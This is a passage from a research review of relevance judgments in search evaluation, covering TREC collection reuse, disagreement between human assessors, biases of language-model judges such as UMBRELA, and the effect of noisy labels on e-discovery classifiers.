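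Researchers still use the collection, and scores have hardly risen. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) had various models reorder the top 100 passages from BM25, a standard word-matching formula. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.750, their own far smaller model 0.757, and RankZephyr, a distilled model from 2023, 0.741. GPT-6.1 Sol beat their model on all four of the track's later collections. The best possible order of the same passages would score 0.892. Lin and colleagues say the remaining gap may reflect room for improvement or errors and omissions in the judgments, but they cannot yet tell which. In *Deal With It*, Clavié, Shandilya and colleagues (2026) tested different ways of dividing the same reordering task among several calls to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and most scored between 0.73 and 0.75. These scores are not directly comparable with 0.81, because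 the systems could only reorder what BM25 had found, but one would expect scores to level off like this if the collection were nearly exhausted.

### Overfitting as a hypothesis

Parry and colleagues measured the changes in rank and how close the best systems came to human judges, but their explanation, that systems have overfitted to the original judgments, is a hypothesis. This overfitting could happen without anyone training a system on those judgments. A developer might choose a large model to imitate because it scores well on the 2019 collection, train a smaller model on its output, and publish the smaller model if it also scores well. After several rounds of this, the published systems may share the original assessors' tastes. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, had already called reusable collections the worst case for this kind of problem, because researchers can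 test as many variants as they like and report only the best.

This explanation only partly fits the changes in rank. If overfitting were the main cause, distilled systems should have fallen under the new judges, but RankZephyr often rose. Systems based on GPT-4o fell significantly when they reordered BM25's results but were steadier when they started from a better list. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to favour passages already near the top, which is unrelated to the assessors' opinions. Some systems may also have changed rank only because their scores were close. A more direct test would be to have NIST's assessors judge new queries and see whether systems developed since 2019 lose more of their lead than older ones.

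Another, simpler problem is that a collection can have too many relevant passages. The Deep Learning track's 2021 collection had so many that its organisers worried about missing judgments and about scores bunching near the maximum. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) reports that they chose the next year's queries differently to reduce the number of relevant passages.

### An old collection and new systems

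The results for TREC-8, from 1999, are somewhat reassuring. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) tested whether its pools had missed relevant documents that neural systems would find. The researchers pooled the top 50 documents from three neural runs, two word-matching runs and 52 old runs that had not contributed to the original pools. NIST assessors then judged the 3,842 documents that had not already been judged. Only 158 were relevant, and 18 of the 50 topics gained none. The tau between the rankings of 134 runs before and after these additions was 0.993 by mean average precision and 0.999 by precision over the top ten documents.

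This is strong evidence that the old pools were thorough, but it does not test whether systems had overfitted to the assessors' opinions. The new assessors did not re-judge the 86,830 documents that already had judgments, and they read those judgments first to get a sense of how their predecessors had decided. The neural systems had been trained on other data and had not been tuned to TREC-8. They were also not very good at the task, ranking between 51st and 96th. Results on individual topics were less stable than the averages. On topic 432, one neural run rose 53 places because its average precision went from 0.002 to 0.019.

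The second judgments from the NeuCLIR track are closer to Voorhees's original experiment, and their topics had full written statements. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* gives separate results for Chinese, Persian and Russian news. The document counts below are sums of its figures.

| | Chinese | Persian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics judged twice | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Official relevant documents that the second assessor accepted | 300 of 637 | 11 of 90 | 193 of 356 |
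| Kappa, two grades | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Tau between system rankings, nDCG | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

The Persian assessors agreed on hardly any relevant documents, and the system rankings also agreed least in Persian, with a tau of 0.65. That is not far above what Palotti and colleagues got from random labels in health search, although the systems and topics were different. None of the three languages reached 0.9, though the small number of topics may be part of the reason. *NormasTCU* (2026) reports a similar case from a comparison of 15 systems on a small Brazilian Portuguese collection. Most of the human judges' labels produced rankings close to the reference, but one judge's labels moved the third-best system to ninth.

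### One labelled passage per query

The 2019 collection uses the passages of a much larger dataset, Microsoft's MS MARCO, which has thousands of test queries but very few labels for each. For each query, a judge looked at about ten passages that Bing had found and marked one, or occasionally more, that contained an answer. The judge did not have to find the best answer or mark all the good ones. Of the 6,980 queries that researchers use for development, 94% have a single labelled passage. A system scores 1 for a query if it ranks the labelled passage first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on down to tenth place. The average over all queries is the mean reciprocal rank.

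Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, noticed that systems often lost credit for putting a better passage above the labelled one. They took a neural system that had fallen to 30th on the public leaderboard and asked crowd workers to compare its first passage with the labelled one for the 5,112 queries where the two differed. The workers preferred the system's passage for 58.6% of these queries. By this measure, the system was better than one that always put the labelled passage first, which would get a perfect score under the original labels.

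Arabzadeh and colleagues then took 500 queries, gathered the top passages from leading systems along with the labelled passage, and had workers compare them in pairs. The passage that won the most comparisons became the new label. For 46 queries, three passages each beat one of the others, so there was no single winner. They rescored 16 systems on the new labels, and tau between the old and new rankings was 0.65. The system previously ranked first dropped to seventh, and the third became first. Among the ten previously best systems, tau calculated from the published scores was only 0.16, so the old ranking was almost no guide to the new order at the top. The imaginary perfect system scored 0.33, well below those ten systems, which scored 0.50 to 0.58.

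The new labels don't necessarily give the true order. They come from crowd workers, who were also asked a different question: which of two passages was better, rather than whether a passage contained an answer. But the old labels could penalise a better answer on any query, so adding queries would not remove this bias. Craswell and colleagues had checked the leaderboard's stability by redrawing its queries at random 1,000 times, and the top system never fell below third place. This tested whether the leader had been lucky with its queries, but every draw used the same labels, so the check could not detect whether they favoured the leader.

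## Language models as judges of search results and chat answers

Language models have made relevance judgments even cheaper than crowd workers did. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, quote Microsoft researchers who had used models, together with expert labellers, for most of Bing's offline scores since late 2022. In a TREC experiment, different people judge different topics and their mistakes partly cancel out, but a single model judges every topic and may make the same kind of mistake on all of them. The resulting rankings of search systems are reliable only if the model's mistakes don't favour particular systems.

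### UMBRELA at TREC 2024

Upadhyay and colleagues tested a model judge during a live evaluation, TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from passages found by a search system. They used only the search part of the track, for which 19 teams submitted 77 runs. The topics were recent Bing queries, so judgments for them were unlikely to be in the model's training data. Their tool, UMBRELA, prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade how relevant a passage is to a query from 0 to 3, considering what the searcher probably wants, how well the passage matches that, and how trustworthy the passage is.

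NIST's assessors judged some topics unaided. For others, UMBRELA first removed the passages it had graded 0, which cut the assessors' work by about 40%. On some of these, the assessors also saw UMBRELA's grades and could change them. The table compares the ranking of runs from UMBRELA's grades with the ranking from the assessors' grades on the same topics. Runs are scored by nDCG over the first 20 passages.

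| How the assessors worked | Topics | Tau after averaging over topics | Average tau on a single topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 27 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| Without the passages UMBRELA graded 0 | 29 | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| Correcting UMBRELA's grades | 30 | 0.867 | 0.718 |

On a typical topic, UMBRELA and an unaided assessor ranked about 22% of run pairs in opposite orders. After averaging over 27 topics, they disagreed on about 5%. With random sets of nine topics, tau averaged 0.77, and with sets of 18 it averaged 0.81. Averaging over topics therefore hides much of the disagreement between a model and a person, as it does between two people.

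Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA can replace assessors for ranking whole runs, and that human help brings no obvious benefit. Their evidence on human help is weaker because each way of working was tested on different topics, and these taus measure agreement with UMBRELA rather than quality. Assessors who see a model's grades may leave them unchanged, which would raise the single-topic figure without improving the judgments. The study also had no second human assessor, so the tau two people would have reached on these runs is unknown. In TREC-4, the tau between human assessors was 0.938.

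UMBRELA graded more leniently than the assessors. In an average pool of 332 passages, the unaided assessors graded 172 as unrelated to the query, while UMBRELA graded only 108 that way. For a query about what Marius changed in the Roman empire, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a page of clues that described him without naming him, and the assessor rejected it. But sometimes UMBRELA was more accurate. For a query about cancer rates "on the east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a document about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, which UMBRELA rejected.

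### Soboroff's ceiling

Soboroff, who co-authored that study, had already argued against using model judgments this way in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). He reasons that judging and searching are the same task, because an assessor and a search system both predict whether a document is relevant. An evaluation treats one set of predictions as correct and scores the others by how well they match it. A system therefore gets a perfect score by reproducing the judge's decisions, and its score drops if it finds a relevant document that the judge wrongly rejected. Soboroff concludes that an evaluation with a model as judge can't show that a system is better than the model, and that a newer, better model will look worse than the old one.

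Soboroff acknowledges that human judgments also impose a ceiling, which Parry and colleagues put at 0.81 on the 2019 collection. He accepts a human ceiling because search systems are meant to understand documents as well as people do. But he sees no reason to treat a language model as the ideal, especially when the systems under test may contain the same model.

His argument shows that a better system can't get a perfect score, but it doesn't show that the judge will rank that system below a worse one. In an invented example, a model judge classifies 85% of documents correctly. Systems A and B make mistakes that are unrelated to the judge's, and system C is a copy of the judge.

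| System | Documents classified correctly | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 81.5% |
| B | 80% | 71% |
| C | 85% | 100% |

The judge correctly ranks A above B, even though A is better than the judge itself. Its only mistake is ranking C first. The ceiling does the most harm when only some systems share the judge's mistakes.

Soboroff allows some exceptions. A model could judge if it had more information about the topics than the systems it was judging, for example from training on human judgments for those topics. A model might also check an assessor's work for slips. When someone at a workshop asked whether flawed model judgments could still be useful, he said they might serve as noisy training data but not as the basis for a rigorous evaluation.

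### Systems that contain the judge

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, used RAG track data to show that a model judge can overrate systems that share its mistakes. A University of Waterloo team had entered a run designed to exploit a model judge. They pooled the top 20 passages from 15 preliminary runs, used GPT-4o to grade and compare them, and put the highest-rated passages first. The run ranked fifth on UMBRELA's judgments and 28th on the human assessors'.

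Reordering results with a model is legitimate and often works. The same team reordered the track's baseline run this way, and it rose from ninth to fourth on the human judgments. Clarke and Dietz therefore expect well-meaning developers to do the same, and they simulated a track in which every team does. They reordered each run by UMBRELA's grades, then compared UMBRELA's ranking of the runs with the assessors' ranking.

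| Runs compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, runs reordered by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five reordered runs, tau was −0.40. The reordering improved the runs on human judgments too, but UMBRELA's scores greatly overstated their quality. Twelve of the reordered runs scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's judgments and 0.68 to 0.72 on the assessors' judgments.

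The low taus among the top runs are weaker evidence than they seem. Those twelve runs have almost the same human score over only 27 topics, so a second assessor might also have ordered them differently. Five runs make only ten pairs, so a tau of −0.40 means UMBRELA reversed seven of them. The inflated scores and the run that came fifth instead of 28th are stronger evidence, because ordinary disagreement between assessors would not particularly favour runs that imitate one assessor.

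Upadhyay and colleagues knew of Soboroff's objection and answered that experiments should settle the question. But few of the runs in their experiment contained anything like the judge, so the tau of 0.890 does not show how UMBRELA would perform once developers had adapted to it. Faggioli and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2023. They reached a tau of 0.86 with an older OpenAI model and still advised against replacing human assessors.

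### Re-rankers as judges

Experiments from 2026 support Soboroff's argument that judging is a form of searching and that this makes model judges biased. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight re-rankers could judge passages as relevant or not. Re-rankers are models that reorder the documents a search system has found. On five collections from TREC's Deep Learning track, they did at least as well as UMBRELA in about 40 to 50% of comparisons, even though their developers had built them only for search.

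Meng and colleagues then used each of the eight re-rankers as a judge to rank nine systems: BM25 alone, and BM25 followed by each re-ranker. Each judge tended to give its own re-ranker the highest score and others from the same family the next highest. For example, the two RankLLaMA models, which differ in size, each ranked itself first and the other second. Judges from RankLLaMA and an older family, monoT5, gave low scores to Rank1, a family of models that write out their reasoning before deciding. They sometimes rated it little better than BM25 alone.

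Human judgments are not neutral either, because Rank1 probably lost credit for relevant passages that nobody had judged. On three of the collections, assessors had judged only 71 to 88% of the passages in Rank1's top ten, compared with about 95% or more for the other re-rankers.

### Overrating

In Carterette and Soboroff's simulations, generous judges damaged rankings more than strict ones, so UMBRELA's generosity is a concern. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found similar generosity in four small open models on two Deep Learning collections. On a four-grade scale, the models gave 45 to 67% of passages a higher grade than NIST's assessors had, and only 5 to 12% a lower one. The models were almost as confident in their wrong grades as in their right ones, so organisers could not use confidence to find the mistakes. They also tended to lower a passage's grade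 when another model had shortened it without changing its meaning.

Mistakes were easier to find when the models compared passages instead of grading them. Yu and colleagues had the models choose the more relevant of two passages, then swapped their order and asked again. The models contradicted themselves on 24 to 45% of pairs. When they chose the same passage both times, they were right 85 to 93% of the time. An organiser can spot a contradiction without knowing the correct answer, but can't tell from a grade alone whether it is inflated.

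Some models are too lenient and others too strict. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) had three models judge whole Wikipedia articles. The small Llama 3.1 8B accepted 90 to 94% of the relevant articles, but also about 70% of the non-relevant ones that search systems had ranked highly. GPT-4o-mini rejected more than 80% of those non-relevant articles, but also 36 to 43% of the relevant ones. When asked to pick out the relevant text, models did worst on long articles with only a small relevant part, which may partly explain the wrong rejections. Since the direction of the error depends on the model, and perhaps on document length, organisers can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

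### Which scores survive a model judge

*NormasTCU* shows that how much a language model overrates documents is only loosely connected to how it ranks search systems. Four auditors from Brazil's federal audit court judged 812 pairs of a query and a legal document on a scale from 0 to 2. Three language models judged the same pairs with two prompts, one for a grade alone and one for a reason followed by a grade. The table covers four of the six combinations of model and prompt. Each tau measures how closely a model's ranking of 15 search systems matches the ranking from the auditors' averaged grades.

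| Model and prompt | Average overrating | Average size of error | Tau, nDCG | Tau, reciprocal rank | Tau, precision over ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, grade only | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reason first | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 mini, reason first | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Sabiazinho-4, reason first | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

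DeepSeek-V3.2 with the grade-only prompt made the smallest errors but produced the worst ranking of the systems by nDCG. Sabiazinho-4, a Brazilian model, produced one of the best rankings despite making the largest errors. It overrated documents from all the systems, which raises every system's score without necessarily changing their order.

The Brazilian researchers conclude that model judgments are good enough for nDCG and reciprocal rank, but not for precision or recall over ten documents. Results on other collections don't support this as a general rule. In the tests by Meng and colleagues, UMBRELA's taus were lower for reciprocal rank (0.77 to 0.87) than for average precision (0.85 to 0.95) on all five collections. In the RAG track, recall over 100 passages had a tau of 0.929, higher than the tau for nDCG over 20.

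Labelling errors matter more when a score depends on few documents or when systems are nearly tied. Reciprocal rank uses only the first relevant document for each query, so one wrong label near the top can change it greatly. In the Brazilian collection, two systems tied for first place in precision with 88 relevant documents in their top tens across all 46 queries, and the next two had 86. Changing the labels of three documents could change which system comes first. To tell whether a score will remain reliable with a model as judge, organisers need to consider the gaps between their systems as well as the type of score.

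### Five model judges and nine chat systems

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether rankings of chat systems also stay the same when the judge changes. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, read answers from two unnamed systems and vote for the better one. Five language models re-judged 4,000 of these comparisons between nine systems from 2025. The comparisons covered 33 of the 36 possible pairs, with about 120 votes for each pair. Each model judged every comparison twice, once with the answers in each order. Han and Kim counted a win only if the model chose the same answer both times, and otherwise recorded a tie.

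They registered their predictions before collecting the results. They expected the same pattern as in search, with poor agreement on single answers (a median kappa below 0.6) and good agreement on the ranking (a median tau above 0.8).

| Judge | Kappa with the votes | Tau with the voters' ranking | Pairs of systems reversed, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
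| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Majority of the five | 0.267 | 0.778 | 4 |

Agreement on single answers was low (median kappa 0.217), but the median tau was only 0.667, so the prediction failed. Two judges came close to the voters' ranking, while GPT-6 Luna reversed almost half the pairs. Combining all five judges did worse than using either of the two best alone.

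The study's design lowers kappa. Han and Kim left out comparisons that the voter had called a tie, so every tie declared by a model counts as a disagreement, and the models declared ties on 12 to 22% of comparisons. Each comparison also has only one vote, from a person who may have read carelessly. Luna's poor result may not reflect its ability, because it ran with its reasoning switched off. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, though for a practical reason.

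The two larger Claude models matched the voters less well than the cheaper Haiku did. They may be worse judges of chat answers, or they may care more about correctness than casual voters do. The votes record only what people preferred, so this experiment can't show which explanation is right.

### Random or systematic disagreement

Han and Kim then tested whether random mistakes alone could explain the taus. For each judge, they simulated another that declared ties and agreed with the voters as often as the real judge did, but whose disagreements were random. Each real judge's tau fell within the range that covered 95% of the simulated results.

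A judge's random mistakes can reverse the order of two systems when there are few comparisons. Suppose voters preferred system X to system Y in 72 of 120 comparisons. A judge that has a 70% chance of matching each vote, and makes its mistakes at random, would give X about 65 wins on average and put Y ahead about 15% of the time. If the chance were 53%, X would average 61 wins and Y would come out ahead 41% of the time. With 1,200 comparisons and the same preferences, the 70% judge would almost never get the order wrong.

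Random mistakes can therefore reverse several pairs when each pair has only 120 votes, and so can a consistent preference for one kind of answer. Each reversal among nine systems changes tau by 0.056, so a few chance reversals produce a wide range of taus, and a biased judge's tau can easily fall within it. The baseline shows that tau can't distinguish random mistakes from systematic bias here, which matters because only random mistakes average out.

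Han and Kim looked directly for systematic disagreement by comparing how judges and voters scored each company's systems. A positive number below means the judge scored the company's systems higher than the voters did, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.101 | +0.081 | −0.019 | −0.159 | −0.190 |
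| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.072 | +0.091 | +0.002 | −0.154 | −0.169 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.104 | +0.126 | +0.099 | −0.066 | −0.032 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.245 | −0.114 | −0.074 | −0.125 | −0.145 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.110 | +0.155 | +0.125 | −0.105 | −0.062 |

Random mistakes pull every system's score towards one half, which raises the scores of weak systems and lowers those of strong ones. The voters had placed Anthropic's three systems last, so random mistakes could explain some of the higher scores Luna gave them. They are a less likely explanation for the results from Opus and Sonnet, which raised the scores of Anthropic's systems and also of Google's, which the voters had placed first and fourth. Both judges also ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters had ranked it seventh. The judges therefore differ systematically from the voters, although tau could not reveal it.

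The judges' preference for their own makers' systems explains only part of the pattern. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite showed this preference, but Haiku marked down other Claude models and favoured Google's systems almost as much as Google's Flash-Lite did. Haiku and Flash-Lite mostly exaggerated the voters' preferences. A judge would produce this exaggeration if it had the same preferences as the average voter but applied them more consistently, because careless votes pull human scores towards one half. On 22 of 23 pairs where the voters clearly preferred one system, these two judges needed only 25 comparisons to identify it reliably. With human votes, eight of the pairs required at least 50 comparisons.

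### Checking one judge with another

Developers without human votes often check a model judge's conclusion against that of another company's model. Han and Kim tested this on 23 pairs of systems for which human voters had a statistically significant preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the voters on 22 pairs and were wrong on the same one, so comparing them would not have revealed the mistake. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven of them. Requiring Luna to agree with either of the other two left eight conclusions, seven of them right, and no conclusion on the other 15 pairs. A second judge can therefore expose a bad one, but two judges may agree and still be wrong.

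On single comparisons, Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna all disagreed with the voter at once 15.8% of the time, whereas independent mistakes would produce 3.5%. Shared bias could explain this, but so could unusual votes, since all sensible judges will disagree with a voter who picks the worse answer. Han and Kim also cite a September 2026 analysis by the Arena team, in which twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons. When all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

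*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the judges most accurate at picking the better of two answers did not always come closest to reproducing Chatbot Arena's order of systems. A developer who chooses the judge that most often matches human labels may therefore not get the best ranking. Rankings also became much less reliable when the systems were close in quality, which is typical when a developer compares successive versions of the same model.

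As with search assessors, the kind of mistakes a judge makes can matter more than how many it makes. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y on 550 of 1,000 prompts. One judge agrees with people 90% of the time, but all 100 of its mistakes are on short answers from X that people preferred. It gives X 450 wins and ranks Y first. Another judge agrees with people 70% of the time, but its mistakes are random. It gives X about 520 wins on average and ranks the systems correctly more than 90% of the time. A developer choosing a judge to rank systems should therefore test how well it ranks similar systems whose order is already known.

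### A few votes at the top of a leaderboard

The top of a ranking based on human votes isn't always secure either. Huang and colleagues (2025) studied leaderboards that use the Bradley-Terry model in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They found that removing a few of the most influential votes, far less than 0.1% of the total, could change which system came first.

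Removing a few votes can change a leaderboard's winner when the top two systems are close. Suppose a leaderboard has 100,000 votes, and its two best systems do equally well against all the others. In their 2,000 direct comparisons, one leads by 1,005 wins to 995. Removing 11 of the leader's wins, or 0.011% of all votes, puts the other system first. Removing 11 votes at random would almost never do this, so the test describes a worst case and does not show that the leader is the wrong one. But a few voters who make the same mistake, or who coordinate to promote one system, could change the winner.

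## Training a search classifier on someone else's judgments

Averaging removes much of the effect that disagreement between judges has on comparisons of finished search systems. But developers also train systems on relevance judgments, and users need a trained system to be right about individual documents. Lawsuits offer the most direct test of whether training is also robust to disagreement, because in a lawsuit one person's idea of relevance is correct by definition.

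### Document review in lawsuits

In American civil cases, each side can demand documents from the other. A company that receives such a request may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and hand over the ones that match, a process called e-discovery. A senior lawyer supervises the search and certifies the result to the court. Webber (2012), in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, calls this lawyer the topic authority and notes that a junior reviewer who disagrees with them has made an error.

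Traditionally, a team of junior lawyers read every document. In the newer method, technology-assisted review, reviewers label some of the documents, a classifier learns from the labels and scores the rest, and reviewers read only the documents with the highest scores. Each label therefore affects the scores of documents that nobody has read. A senior lawyer's time is expensive, so firms would like cheaper people to label the training documents.

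### A quarter more reading

Webber and Pickens (2013), in *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy*, trained classifiers on alternative assessors' judgments and tested them against the authoritative assessor's. Yes/no classification was significantly worse than after training on the authoritative assessor's own judgments. Ranking quality fell less, but a reader would still have to go 25% deeper into the list, on average, to find the same number of relevant documents.

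The judgments came from Voorhees's TREC-4 experiment, as Webber explained in a comment on the lawyer Ralph Losey's blog post *Less Is More* (2013). There, changing the assessor reversed the order of only about 3% of pairs of systems. The two results are compatible, because a loss that affected all systems equally would leave their order unchanged. A law firm that trains one classifier still has to read more documents to make up for the loss, however other classifiers perform.

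Having a junior lawyer label the training documents saves a fixed amount, but the weaker ranking that results adds a reading cost that grows with the size of the case. Suppose, with invented prices, that a classifier needs 2,000 labelled documents, at $8 each from the senior lawyer or $1.50 each from a junior one. Using the junior lawyer saves $13,000, but reviewers then have to read 25% more documents, at $1.50 each. If they would have read 20,000 after training by the senior lawyer, the extra 5,000 cost $7,500 and the firm is $5,500 better off. If they would have read 100,000, the extra 25,000 cost $37,500 and the firm loses $24,500. Webber also thought that cheaper trainers might save money overall, and warned that the TREC-4 data were not very representative of e-discovery.

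### Why yes/no decisions suffer more than rankings

Simple arithmetic can explain part of the difference. Let p be the probability that the topic's author would accept a certain kind of document, and q the probability that a second assessor would. If the second assessor accepts a share a of the documents the author accepts, and a share c of those the author rejects, then

q = p × a + (1 − p) × c.

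In the corrected TREC-4 estimates given earlier, the author judged 82 of every thousand documents relevant. The first secondary assessor accepted 42 of those 82 and 48 of the other 918, so a = 0.512, c = 0.052, and q = 0.052 + 0.460p. Because q rises with p, a classifier that learned q perfectly would rank documents in the same order as one that learned p.

Yes/no decisions are different because a classifier normally accepts a document when its estimated probability of relevance is above one half, and q is above one half only if p is above 0.97. If the author would accept a document 80% of the time, q is 0.42 and the classifier rejects it. Lowering the cut-off to 0.28 would correct this, but the firm needs the authority's judgments on at least a sample of documents to find that number.

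When labels are limited, the ranking also gets worse. As p goes from 0 to 1, q rises by only 0.46, so relevant and non-relevant documents look more alike in the training data. *Less Is More* (2013), the third part of Losey's series, describes the same problem, in which the software treats the vocabulary of relevant documents as weak evidence because trainers marked too many of those documents as irrelevant. The formula assumes that the second assessor's disagreement depends only on the author's answer. If it depends on what a document is about, even unlimited labels will not correct the ranking.

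### Finding documents and deciding about them

Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, used the same TREC-4 judgments and concluded that weaker labels hardly affect a system's effectiveness, which seems at first to contradict Webber and Pickens. Their system shows the user the documents it scores highest, retrains on the user's judgments, and repeats this until few relevant documents turn up. They simulated its use by each of the two secondary assessors on 49 topics and checked the results against the topic author's judgments.

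| How the result was chosen | Recall | Precision | Documents read per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secondary assessor reads the whole collection | 0.57 | 0.69 | 567,528 |
| Everything the system shows the assessor | 0.94 | 0.06 | 22,911 |
| Only what the assessor then accepts | 0.55 | 0.81 | 22,911 |
| As above, with the other secondary assessor settling doubtful cases | 0.64 | 0.82 | 23,662 |

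After training on someone else's judgments, the system still showed the assessor 94% of the documents the author wanted, but the assessor rejected about two fifths of them. Most of the loss therefore came from these rejections, not from the ranking. In the last row, the other assessor judged only the documents on which the first assessor and the system's cut-off disagreed. This took about 750 extra readings per topic and recovered some of the lost documents.

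The experiment did not include a system trained on the author's judgments, so it cannot show how much less reading such a system would have needed. Cormack and Grossman based their conclusion partly on comparisons between the two secondary assessors. On one topic, the first assessor would have found 34% of the relevant documents by reading everything, and the second would have found 59%, yet the systems trained on their judgments found relevant documents at nearly the same rate. As in Voorhees's experiment, gaps in the secondary assessors' judgments may also hide some of the effect of disagreement.

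### Random mistakes and consistent differences

Two trainers can agree with the authority equally often and produce different classifiers. Suppose 1,000 emails are relevant to a request about the destruction of documents, and 100 of them are about deleting spare copies. One trainer mislabels 100 of the relevant emails at random. Another thinks spare copies don't count and marks all 100 emails about them as irrelevant. The first trainer's mistakes are scattered among similar emails with correct labels, so the classifier can still give most relevant emails high scores. The second trainer's labels train the classifier to treat emails about spare copies as irrelevant, and more labels from the same person will reinforce the error.

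In 2008, Reidsma and Carletta made this argument about language data in general. They wrote that machine learning can tolerate low agreement between labellers if the disagreement looks like random noise, but if the disagreement follows consistent patterns, a classifier learns them along with the real patterns in the data. If the test labels contain the same patterns of disagreement, the classifier will score higher than it should. They therefore warned against relying on the common rule that a kappa of 0.8 makes data safe to use.

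In *Relation between Agreement Measures on Human Labeling and Machine Learning Performance*, Passonneau, Lippincott and colleagues (2008) trained and tested classifiers on seven people's labels for art history texts, swapping one person's labels for another's. The classifiers often did well despite low agreement among the labellers, and they did better on categories where the labellers agreed more. But how well a classifier learned from one person's labels did not correlate with the quality of those labels. This may be because a consistent labeller is easy to learn from, even if they apply the wrong rule.

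A classifier may also learn habits that its trainer later drops. In a second experiment, Cormack and Grossman worked with a Virginia state archivist who had classified 401,960 emails from a former governor's office. Two years later, he judged a sample again without seeing his earlier decisions. His two rounds of decisions about which emails to restrict from public view overlapped by 64%. A classifier trained on the first round overlapped with that round by 68% and with the second by 56%. All three overlaps were about 80% on a clearer task, finding emails that the state had to preserve because of the Virginia Tech shooting. The classifier may have learned something peculiar to the first round of restriction decisions, or the archivist may just have been less careful in the second.

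The choice of training documents can matter as much as the choice of who labels them. In *Evaluating Expertise and Sample Bias Effects for Privilege Classification in E-Discovery*, Vinjumur trained classifiers to recognise emails that a company may withhold as confidential between lawyer and client. Each training set had about 280 emails with their attachments, and an expert, the topic authority, had judged the 252 in the test set. Randomly chosen emails with ordinary reviewers' labels gave the best results. Emails that reviewers had disagreed about, or that teams had appealed to the authority, gave worse results whether the labels came from the reviewers or from the authority. The authority's labels clearly helped only one of three types of classifier. The test was small and its margins of error were wide, but it suggests that a firm should not spend all of its expert's time labelling the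 hardest cases.

### A perfect fit to one assessor

More training cannot remove the difference between two assessors. *Impact of assessor disagreement on ranking performance* (Metrikov, Pavlu and Aslam, 2012) studied how well a ranker that fits one assessor perfectly would score under another. In the invented example of Ruth and Paul, a ranker that moves Ruth's five relevant documents to the top and otherwise keeps the original order has an average precision of 1 on her judgments. Paul's four relevant documents are now at ranks 1, 3, 4 and 7, so the ranker scores 0.75 on his. The original list scored 0.67 on Paul's judgments, so training on Ruth's helped him too, but the ranker cannot learn from her judgments how to do any better for him.

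When several assessors judge each document, developers can at least avoid treating every label as certain. *A Modification of LambdaMART to Handle Noisy Crowdsourced Assessments* (2013), a follow-up by Metrikov and others, adapts a standard ranking algorithm that learns from pairs of documents. It first uses the workers' answers to estimate how likely each document is to be relevant, with a method related to Dawid and Skene's. It then trains on the probability that one document is better than the other instead of on a definite preference.

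Suppose document A is relevant with probability 0.9 and document B with probability 0.4. Ordinary training would round these to yes and no and treat A as the certain winner. If the relevance of each is independent of the other's, the chance that only A is relevant is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and that only B is relevant is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. In the remaining cases, neither is better. Training that uses these figures pushes the two scores apart less strongly than it would if the workers had been unanimous about the pair. This reduces the harm from scattered mistakes, but not from mistakes that all the workers share.

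### Five pages of instructions

If trainers misunderstand what the authority wants, clearer instructions ought to help. *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement* (Webber, Toth and Desamito, 2012) tested this on a request from TREC's Legal track for documents about the destruction or retention of evidence. Two final-year high school students judged about 234 documents using the one-sentence request and about 234 others using five pages of guidelines with examples. The topic authority had written the guidelines after spending dozens of hours answering questions from the participating teams. The official judgments included the authority's rulings on appeals.

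| Kappa between | One-sentence request | Five-page guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The two students | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| First student and official judgments | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Second student and official judgments | 0.71 | 0.64 |

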